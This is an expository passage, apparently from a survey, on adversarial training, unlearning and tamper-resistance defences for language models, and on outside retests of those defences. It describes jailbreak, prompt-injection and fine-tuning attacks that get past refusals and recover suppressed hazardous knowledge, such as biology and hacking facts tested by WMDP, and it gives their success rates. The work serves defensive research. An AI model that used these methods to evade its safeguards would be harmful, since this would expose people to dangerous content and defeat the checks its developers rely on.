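The proposed remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses the diffusion model to write training prompts. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues fixed a harmful answer and sampled 1,000 prompts that might lead to it. They tried each prompt on the model they wanted to protect, had an automatic judge score the answers, and kept the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded fell from 88% to 36% on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen2.5-14B it fell from 93% to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT-GCG.

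Training on the sampled prompts alone isn't enough. Without the inner embedding attack, Inpainting succeeded on 23% of requests, compared with 32% against the full method, but Best-of-N succeeded on 88%. With the embedding attack, Best-of-N never succeeded. The method needs both because the embedding attack protects against small edits and the sampled prompts protect against new wordings.

Training on more sampled prompts helped. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time after training on one prompt per behaviour, and 22% after training on 16. The second figure is lower than the 32% in the table, which also comes from 16 prompts, possibly because the models in this experiment answered only about 40% of harmless requests. The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as the number. After training on the 16 least effective samples, Inpainting succeeded 61% of the time, a worse result than training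 on the single most effective sample.

That selection is a search for strong attacks, since it keeps the best 16 of 1,000 attempts against the target model. This broad search runs once, before training, so it doesn't adapt as the model learns. DAT combines it with a narrow search that runs continually.

DAT adds new ways of asking for the same 100 behaviours but no new behaviours, so most of the improvement comes from narrowing the attack-set gap rather than the coverage gap, as these gaps are defined here.

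The search gap is a less likely explanation for the earlier failures. Hu and colleagues varied the number of inner steps together with the strength of the penalty that keeps the model useful, and DAT consistently offered a better trade-off between resisting Inpainting and answering harmless requests than continuous training or MixAT-GCG. In their main runs, they limited the embedding attack's number of steps but not its size. A search gap is hard to define in that setup because the number of steps determines both how far the attack can go and how well it searches.

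The headline result favors DAT because Inpainting, the strongest test attack, uses the same sampling method that produced the training prompts. The test requests came from a different collection, but the model had trained on 1,600 prompts of the same type. The other attacks give a fairer comparison. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 8% of requests against DAT and 4% against continuous training, while PAIR succeeded on 8% and 13%. With 100 requests, both differences could be chance. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to zero, which is better evidence that DAT also helps against rewrites from another source. Translations and past-tense rewrites, which motivated the work, would be a fairer test still, but they aren't among the five attacks.

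Hu and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss averaged over sampled prompts is within 2Mε of R_pop if the loss never exceeds M in size and the total variation distance between the diffusion model's distribution of prompts and the real one is at most ε on average. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. If M is 5 and ε is 0.1, the averaged loss and R_pop can differ by at most 1.

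The bound doesn't certify the trained models, because nobody has measured ε for human requests and the loss in the experiments is a difference of log-probabilities, which has no fixed upper limit. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution that the theorem describes. Since the most effective prompts gave much better results than the least effective ones, matching the real distribution may be the wrong goal.

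### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

WARDEN, the method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, leaves the inner attack alone and changes how the trainer combines its results. Continuous training normally averages the loss over all the attacked requests in a batch. WARDEN instead lowers, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the individual losses,

$$\tau\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

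where L_i is the loss on request i. Each request then influences the outer step in proportion to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. With two requests whose losses are 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight when τ is 1 and 55% when τ is 10. WARDEN either learns τ along with the model's weights or recalculates it at every step.

The table compares attack success, averaged over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, with answers to 40 simple harmless requests.

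| Model and method | How WARDEN sets τ | Attack success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, continuous | Recalculated | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, continuous | Learned | 6.3% → 0.0% | 100% → 65% |
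| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | Learned | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

The gains are largest where the original training left many weaknesses. Two of the five gains come with a large increase in refusals, so part of the improvement there may be general caution. The results also depend on how the weighting is set. With τ held fixed at one value, the CAPO version of Mistral-7B had an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than with no reweighting.

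Reweighting can only use the attacks the inner loop has found. It may help the trainer make better use of them, but it can't supply a missing rewrite or a stronger perturbation, so it doesn't directly close any of the three gaps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. Their four test attacks don't include Inpainting, which MixAT-GCG did so badly against, so the low figures in the table aren't evidence that WARDEN would do better there.

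### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In all these tests, researchers ran standard attacks from a list. Nasr and colleagues instead chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 defences, used large computing budgets, and checked the successes by hand. Three of the defences train the model on attacks: circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of harmful requests against circuit breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of prompt injections against AI agents, but a search in which a language model proposed changes to the injection reached 96%. Most of the successful attacks on these defences were written in plain language and imitated messages from the system's operator.

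Nasr and colleagues blame the use of fixed or weak attacks. They point out that image classifiers have become meaningfully robust only through training with attacks optimised inside the training loop, and only against the space of attacks in that loop. R2D2, continuous training, latent training and MixAT all run an attacker inside the loop, but none is among the 12 defences. The results are therefore a severe warning about training on prepared attacks, but only indirect evidence about in-loop training.

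Data Sentinel, one of the defences in the study, checks incoming text for prompt injections by asking a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system flags the text. The developers trained this detector with a min-max objective to make it sensitive to attacks that adapt to it, and reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it every time. For example, their attack on a sentiment-analysis system redefined the task so that the model sorted spam instead, and the detector did not flag the text.

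That failure looks like a gap in the set of attacks used in training, because it came from changing the meaning of the task rather than from searching for a stronger version of a familiar attack. StruQ has at least two gaps, because the adaptive attack used plain-language prefixes and Yang and colleagues had already found working suffixes that ordinary GCG missed. The success of Best-of-N and Inpainting against circuit breakers in Hu and colleagues' tests also suggests that the training data left out some attacks.

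Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the words. As inner attackers, these are slower than shifting embeddings, but they produce prompts that a real attacker could send.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless the model still answers ordinary questions. Earlier evaluations had put requests in the chatbot's normal conversation format when testing safety but not when testing usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues used that format for both and found that R2D2's model refused many harmless requests, especially ones phrased like the harmful training data.

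Later methods have the same problem to varying degrees. Llama-3-8B answered 66% of harmless XSTest requests before continuous, latent or mixed training, and about 45% after each of them. The continuously trained model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed, though, going from 63.8% to 63.7%. The measured answer rate also depends on which harmless requests are used. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their latent-trained Llama-3-8B answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but GPT-4 had written those requests in the style of their training data, whereas XSTest is designed to detect needless refusals.

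Answers can also get worse without turning into refusals. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training* measured how often a judge model preferred each chatbot's answers, before and after continuous training, to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success, before → after | Answers preferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
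| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 64.0% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% |

The three models that resisted GCG best after training lost at least 40 points of answer quality, while the other three lost 14 to 22. This pattern suggests that some of the apparent robustness comes from a general loss of ability or willingness to answer, though six models are too few to establish a rule.

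The trade-off can also differ between two runs of the same method. Zhang and colleagues tested two continuously trained versions of Llama-3-8B. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the version that other researchers released, which answered 85% of simple harmless requests. It succeeded on 22.5% against the version that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves with the public code, which answered every harmless request. A comparison of attack success alone would make the released model look nine times safer and miss that it answered fewer harmless requests.

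Hu and colleagues therefore compared methods at similar levels of helpfulness. When they adjusted DAT so that the model answered nearly as many harmless requests as the original Llama-3-8B, it resisted Inpainting only about as well as the earlier methods did at their lower levels of helpfulness. A developer who won't accept more refusals of harmless requests can use DAT to avoid the earlier methods' loss of helpfulness, but has to give up most of DAT's extra robustness.

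## Unlearning tested by attempts to recover the knowledge

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model and only stops the model from sharing it. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge, so that a successful jailbreak can't reveal it. Developers might use unlearning on details that could help someone build a biological weapon, or on private data and copyrighted books.

### How unlearning changes a model

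Most methods fine-tune a finished model on two collections of text. The forget set contains the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set contains material the model should still handle well. The trainer minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where λ sets the balance between them. The simplest forget loss is minus the usual cross-entropy. Minimising it, a procedure known as gradient ascent, makes the right answers in the forget set less and less likely. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training can keep pushing until the model writes gibberish. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids this with a loss that levels off:

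$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\Big(1+\Big(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

Here p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the answer y, and p_θ is the current probability. If β is 1, the loss starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.02 once the answer is 100 times less likely, so making the answer even less likely would barely reduce the loss.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead. It trains the model to produce a random vector at one layer when it reads text from the forget set, and to keep its activations for other text unchanged. Che and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B by retraining only three of its 32 layers, so the other 29 kept their original weights. Any knowledge in the later layers was still there, but those layers now received meaningless input when the model read text from the forget set.

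A low score on direct questions may therefore mean that the training removed the knowledge, or that it suppressed it, leaving it in the weights but preventing it from reaching the answer. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to forget J. K. Rowling. The model failed to name the author of Harry Potter, but correctly answered a question about who created the magical world that includes Diagon Alley.

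### Relearning tests

Testers usually distinguish removal from suppression by fine-tuning the unlearned model and seeing how quickly the knowledge comes back. But if the fine-tuning text contains the answers, the model may be learning them from that text. Testers can avoid this by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts and asking about others. Deeb and Roger did this in 2024, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites their recovery rates of over 88%. Another option is to fine-tune on harmless text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) follows a common set-up with one run on 10 examples from the forget set and another on 1,000 from the retain set.

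The best control is a model that never saw the unlearned text. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a network that stores knowledge of the Harry Potter books in a separate part, and its developers can switch that part off. With it off, the model relearned the books at about the same speed as one trained without them. Few studies have such a control, because it requires training a second model from scratch.

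Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either. Rosati and colleagues analyse a model with a single weight, which is also its output. The weight starts at zero, and the right answer is either 1 or −1. Suppose one training step moves the weight a tenth of the way to the right answer, and 50 more steps pull it back towards zero, leaving it at 0.0005 or −0.0005. A direct question reveals almost nothing, and fine-tuning takes practically as long as it would from zero, but the sign of the weight still gives the answer.

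Some tests try to recover the knowledge without changing the model's weights. Plain GCG, which searches for a prompt that makes the model output a particular string of tokens, works poorly against RMU because that objective gives the search little guidance when the activations behind the output are scrambled. Testers therefore use a version that searches for a prompt that makes the unlearned model's activations resemble the original model's.

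### Putting the recovery attempt inside training

A developer can also make the attempt to recover the knowledge part of training. The ideal forget objective is then

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where L is the cross-entropy on the forgotten answer y. The max and min have swapped places compared with the formula for classifiers, because the attacker now wants a low loss on y and the trainer wants a high one.

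Yuan and colleagues' method, latent adversarial unlearning, applies latent adversarial training to the forget set, using six inner steps to shift the activations at layer 4. The change δ could instead be extra tokens in the prompt, but they judged that there were too many possible prompts to search during training.

The attack can also be a small change to the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where the small weight changes from relearning are enough to reverse the unlearning. Training against the worst small weight change is meant to find a flatter minimum.

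### A suffix attack and a latent remedy

Yuan and colleagues tested ordinary NPO with an attack based on GCG. They unlearned ten real-world topics, each from a separate copy of Llama-3-8B, and searched for suffixes that brought back the answers. When they optimised the suffixes on the original model, without access to the unlearned one, they reported recovering the knowledge in 55.2% of questions.

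The 55.2% is a ROUGE-L recall score, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The suffixes raised this score by at most 15.25 points in any setting, so the unlearned models must already have scored about 40% on questions without a suffix. Most of the 55.2% therefore reflects incomplete unlearning rather than a strong attack. Suffixes optimised on the original model worked almost as well as those optimised on the unlearned one, which is more worrying because attackers can often get the original model.

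The table shows the effect of adding latent attacks to two unlearning methods without a retain loss. The scores are again ROUGE-L, and "related topics" are ones the model should still know.

| Model and method | Unlearned topic, without → with latent attacks | Related topics, without → with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 40.3 → 15.5 | 75.1 → 63.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 68.4 → 57.2 | 79.8 → 74.0 |
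| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 38.3 → 18.7 | 66.7 → 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 52.4 → 30.2 | 41.4 → 24.3 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise the benefit as an improvement of over 53.5% in unlearning with a loss of less than 11.6% in related knowledge, which roughly matches the average for NPO. Gradient ascent improved by only 9 to 42%, and in the last row it lost 41% of its score on related topics.

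The suffix attack raised scores by about half as much as before when it was repeated on models trained with NPO and latent attacks. The latent attacks therefore gave some protection against a kind of attack that training never included.

In a test on one unlearned model, a longer inner search didn't always help. Scores on the forgotten topic improved as the number of inner steps rose from zero, then got worse as it rose further. Even zero steps, which left a small random shift, did better than no shift. The shift worked best in early layers and didn't work at all on the embeddings. That failure is surprising, since continuous adversarial training attacks embeddings successfully when the aim is refusal. These patterns come from a single model, so the evidence for them is weak.

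### A high forgetting score and a high attack success rate

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues reported a much larger gap between direct questions and attacks. They taught a 3-billion-weight Llama model invented biographies of 200 authors, then used four methods to make it unlearn two of them. A second language model rewrote the questions in eight styles, such as role-play and appeals to authority, and retried when it failed.

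| Unlearning method | Forget Quality (1 is best) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget Quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the two authors. With only 40 questions, a high p-value may just mean that the test couldn't detect a difference. Even the attack style closest to a plain question succeeded 77.5 to 82.5% of the time.

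However, the success rates are probably too high. The automatic judge counted an answer as a leak if it scored above 0.2 out of 1. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the judge on seven, and two of the other three were plausible but wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. Guessing is also a problem, because the main example of recovered knowledge is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. Gupta and colleagues compare their results with the model before unlearning, but running the same attacks on a model that never saw the biographies would show how much guessing contributes.

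### Relearning from two examples

Sheshadri and colleagues added their latent attacks to several existing unlearning methods. To unlearn Harry Potter, they started from a method that trains the model on text rewritten to remove book-specific names and details. When the prompt included a plot summary, this method alone reduced the model's score for familiarity with the books from 0.575 to 0.116, and adding latent attacks reduced it to 0.039. In Spanish, the score fell from 0.683 to 0.038 with the method alone and to 0.012 with the attacks added. Adding the attacks also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 45.6% to 43.9%.

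They also made Zephyr-7B unlearn the material behind WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons and hacking. In their relearning attack, they trained the model on just two examples from the forget set for up to 20 steps. The table shows its accuracy afterwards. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Biology after relearning | Hacking after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning or relearning | 62.5% | 43.2% |
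| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with latent attacks | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with latent attacks | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Two examples can't teach a model most of what a broad biology test covers, so gradient ascent must have left the knowledge in the weights. On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning training didn't include latent attacks, and 59.9% when it did.

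The benefit is less certain for RMU than for gradient ascent. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs varied a lot. For RMU on biology, latent attacks lowered the relearned score by 7.3 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Even if the benefit is real, more than half of the lost performance came back after 20 steps on two examples.

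### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran a larger test on Llama-3-8B. They used eight unlearning methods to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP tests, and saved eight copies of the model during each training run. They also included a publicly released model trained with TAR, the tamper-resistance method of Tamirisa and colleagues, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model in eleven ways, five that changed the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for the best copy from five of the methods.

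| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent attacks | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR was the most resistant to recovery attempts, but the resulting model's writing was often not fluent. The model scored 1.2 on a ten-point conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original.

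Che and colleagues report that up to 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the other methods, though they also list runs of 25 and 50 steps in their settings. The most informative attack was a single step of fine-tuning on 64 short passages from harmless biology papers, which raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. These passages contained none of the hazardous material, so the models must have retained the knowledge after unlearning.

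### Can a broad attack stand in for unknown narrow ones?

Developers use latent attacks as substitutes for prompts that nobody has thought of yet, and an attacker who can change the weights has even more freedom. Che and colleagues' data can test whether these broader attacks can substitute for narrower ones, both when evaluating a finished model and when training one.

There is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning is a strong enough attack for evaluation. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private attack that the people preparing the models hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract. But the estimate can be far too cautious for a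 hosted chatbot. With circuit breakers, fine-tuning brought accuracy to 66%, while the best prompt attack reached 28%.

Predicting which models are most vulnerable to prompts is harder. Attacks on embeddings and activations, removing 15% of the weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated text all correlated with the five known prompt attacks. Correlations with the Institute's private attack were weaker, and only those for weight removal and fine-tuning on unrelated text clearly held up. Che and colleagues also used sets of four attacks to predict the worst result from a prompt. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the sets could include attacks on activations or weights. Success on WMDP was mostly a poor predictor of how models did on a different biology test from the Institute. The 65 models are also less varied than their number suggests, because nearly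 all are snapshots of eight training runs on the same original model.

The broad attack did worse as a training method. RMU with latent attacks was no better than plain RMU at resisting prompts, which raised accuracy by seven points with latent attacks and eight without. Fine-tuning recovered 84% of the lost accuracy with latent attacks and 70% with plain RMU. This contradicts the result of Sheshadri and colleagues, who warn that the method is sensitive to the choice of layers and the size of the attack. The two studies also used different models. *Deep Ignorance* combined latent attacks with circuit breakers and found little overall difference, except for better resistance to some prompt attacks.

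The difference between evaluation and training makes sense because the evaluator is less constrained. An evaluator can fine-tune the weights without any limit on how far they move. A latent attack during training can shift activations only slightly, at a few layers, and has only a handful of steps to find a damaging shift. Latent attacks cover a broad range because they aren't tied to particular words, but they don't cover everything that a prompt or a fine-tuning run can do.

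### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* tried to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge at all, and its training used no inner adversary. The researchers filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents. A milder filter used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents before dropping them. Even using the classifier throughout would have added less than 1% to the computation.

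Three other language models could answer 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions from the answer choices alone, so those questions are a poor test of the filtering's effect. On the remaining 868 questions, strict filtering reduced accuracy from 43.2% to 34.7%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, over 10,000 steps of 16 passages each. The filtered models resisted this better than unfiltered models with circuit breakers, whether or not the circuit-breaker training included latent attacks. The longest attack in ten earlier studies had 3,000 steps with one example per step, and the longest by Sheshadri and colleagues had 20 steps. These figures are the most steps each study tried, and some methods failed after far fewer.

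Circuit breakers soon stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which is clearer evidence that they had suppressed the knowledge without removing it from the model. The same fine-tuning didn't change the scores of the models trained on filtered data.

Filtering has several limits:

- The model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Filtered models did well on biology questions when they had a passage containing the answer. Circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.
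- It seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. Filtering toxic text out of another model's training data gave it little extra resistance to fine-tuning.
- It has to happen before pretraining, so it can't fix an existing model.

The cost of attack data may matter as much as the number of steps. Creating WMDP's test and training documents cost over $200,000, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material might need expert help. If so, a defence that forces the attacker to find more data is useful even if the extra computing time is cheap.

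In Rosati and colleagues' retest, rescaling the query and key weights sped up the attack on a filtered model, but rescaling can also slow an attack. Dividing the unfiltered model's query weights by 24 and multiplying its key weights by 24 left its answers unchanged but raised the number of updates it needed to reach 60% accuracy on the attacker's training questions from 125 to 225. The filtered model needed 150 without rescaling. A model that had seen the hazardous text therefore learned more slowly than one that hadn't, so relearning speed alone can't show which of two models still has the knowledge.

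### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical papers a model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows this count relative to filtering alone.

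| Model size (weights) | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3× | 3.1× |
| 224 million | 1.4× | 4.1× |
| 521 million | 1.4× | 13.5× |
| 1.03 billion | 1.5× | 20.4× |

Gradient ascent is one of the crudest unlearning methods and, when applied after training, one of the easiest to reverse. But it worked far better than RMU when Glarou and Jaggi spread it through pretraining. The largest model's score on a general text test barely changed, though it did somewhat worse on biology questions.

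In absolute terms the protection was small. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 0.01% of the amount used in its pretraining, compared with only 0.1 million for filtering alone. The much higher figure in *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens, comes from a different kind of test. WMDP tests for specific facts, whereas predicting medical text depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly. When Glarou and Jaggi ran longer attacks and tested medical questions, the suppressed model stayed ahead of one trained without the filtered documents, but by the end it was no better than a model trained with individual medical words filtered out instead of whole documents.

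## Defences against fine-tuning, retested by other researchers

Most unlearning methods fail against fine-tuning, an attack their training never simulates. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates fine-tuning during training, and it held up best in Che and colleagues' tests. Other groups have retested TAR and several related defences with attacks the developers hadn't tried.

### How TAR works

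To keep hazardous knowledge out of an attacker's reach, Tamirisa and colleagues begin with an unlearning stage similar to RMU. This brings accuracy on WMDP's biology questions down to about the level of guessing, but fine-tuning easily reverses it. The second stage is meant to make the change last. Each outer step works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks one of several simulated attackers, which differ in their training data and learning rates.
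2. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps as that attacker would.
3. At points along the way, such as every fourth step, it measures the attacker's progress on hazardous text that the attacker didn't train on.
4. It averages the gradients from those points and applies them to the original weights, together with a gradient that preserves ordinary abilities.

The outer loop runs for 750 steps. Each simulated run is measured at several points, so it can represent up to 16 attacks of different lengths. The method applies the copy's gradients directly to the original weights, a first-order shortcut that avoids differentiating through the attacker's training.

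### A loss that stalls the attacker

The attacker tries to lower the cross-entropy on hazardous text, so the obvious objective for the outer loop is to raise it. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the loss was low later in the run, so an attacker who kept training soon recovered.

They got better results by training the attacked model to be uncertain. If it gives token v a probability of p_v, the outer loop maximises the entropy:

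$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. A model that is still in that state after an attack also has a cross-entropy of 11.76 on the right token. By the end of training, the entropy was high at every step of the simulated attacks. In a separate test with 1,000 steps, the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% for the right token. The same attack undid LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, in fewer than 20 steps.

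### What the developers found

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked TAR models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, normally for 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%.

| Subject | Undefended model | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
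| Hacking | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Most of the resistance came from the simulated attacks. With the unlearning stage alone, biology accuracy after an attack averaged 61.6%. The full defence also lowered general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology version. Reducing the weight on the tamper-resistance loss kept general knowledge at 62.5%, but biology accuracy after an attack rose to 39.9%.

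In the first of two further experiments on the inner attack, Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. The real attacker's loss stayed higher and took longer to fall when the simulated attack was longer. This is direct evidence that a stronger inner attack produces a more resistant model, although the experiment used only one test attack and no simulated attack longer than 64 steps.

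The second experiment widened the set of attacks used in training. Early versions of TAR had failed against an attacker that switched datasets partway through. Adding a 64-step attack of this general kind cut that attacker's average result from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. So the defence's strength depended on both the length and the variety of the simulated attacks.

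TAR did much less to protect refusal. Fine-tuning attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests to 72.5% on the ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model and 63.9% on the TAR version. Before any fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded more often on the TAR version (31.4%) than on the ordinary model (14.7%).

### Booster's single step

Booster is a simpler relative of TAR that aims to preserve refusals. Zloczower and colleagues describe it as penalising the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step. If θ′ stands for the weights after that step, the training loss is roughly

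$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)+\lambda\big(L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')\big)$$

A small difference between the two harmful losses means that the attacker's first step achieves little. The formula does not directly limit later steps, so Booster is especially exposed to short-horizon bias.

### Small changes that broke TAR

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the released biology model. They first repeated three of the original attacks five times each, using the developers' code with different random seeds. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third recovered about 45% accuracy. In the retest, the best run of each attack exceeded 60% accuracy, close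 to that of the undefended model. The original figures were within the range of the new runs, so the developers had reported real results that happened to be favourable to their defence.

Replacing the developers' training code with a widely used fine-tuning program also made the attacks more reliable, as did a small change to the learning-rate schedule. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's apparent strength to enormous gradients in the first few steps, which they suspect caused updates large enough to damage the model. Once they steadied the start of training, the attacker's loss fell smoothly and most of the knowledge came back. This resembles gradient masking, because the defence disrupted the attacker's optimiser without removing the knowledge the attacker wanted.

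The knowledge also came back when the researchers fine-tuned the model only on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, so the model must have retained it. An attacker didn't need to fine-tune the first released version. Putting the test questions in Llama's ordinary chat format and reading the full answers raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45%. A second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

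Qi and colleagues also object to reporting an average over the 28 attacks. Twenty of them were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training small added matrices, and LoRA largely broke the defence in the developers' own tests. If two attacks recovered 70% accuracy and the other 26 stayed at 25%, the average would be a reassuring 28%, but a real attacker would use one of the two that worked.

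The same study retested RepNoise, a defence that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise and doesn't use a simulated attacker in training. At two of the three learning rates its developers tested, the most successful of five attack runs made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour. TAR's problems therefore aren't limited to defences that train against simulated attacks.

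### The developers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper in response and reported two mistakes. One was that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a lot of hazardous text. They blamed this text for the weakness to a change of prompt format, and retraining on cleaned data removed that weakness.

The other mistake was a fault in how a software library shuffled data. The fault overrode the random seeds, so the test attacks used data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used in training. Part of the measured resistance was therefore specific to those orders. With the fault corrected, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack five times. The model resisted consistently for the first 500 steps, but then results varied between runs.

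The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands, and acknowledges that TAR's robustness to LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates is uneven. Since Qi and colleagues' main attacks ran for 1,000 steps, the two groups now largely agree. Training against 64 simulated steps can protect against many attacks several times as long, but the protection becomes unreliable well before 5,000 steps.

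### Thousands of steps claimed, hundreds confirmed

TAR's history fits a wider pattern. *TamperBench* cites a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which compared developers' claims with outside tests. Papers on defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers had found resistance to several hundred at most. Step counts are only a rough measure because learning rates differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of tenfold or more.

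Zloczower and colleagues isolated the effect of duration by keeping everything else about the attack fixed. They retested six defences, including Booster, on four models at three learning rates, and measured each run at 21 points. Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The average increase was 0.372 on StrongREJECT, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

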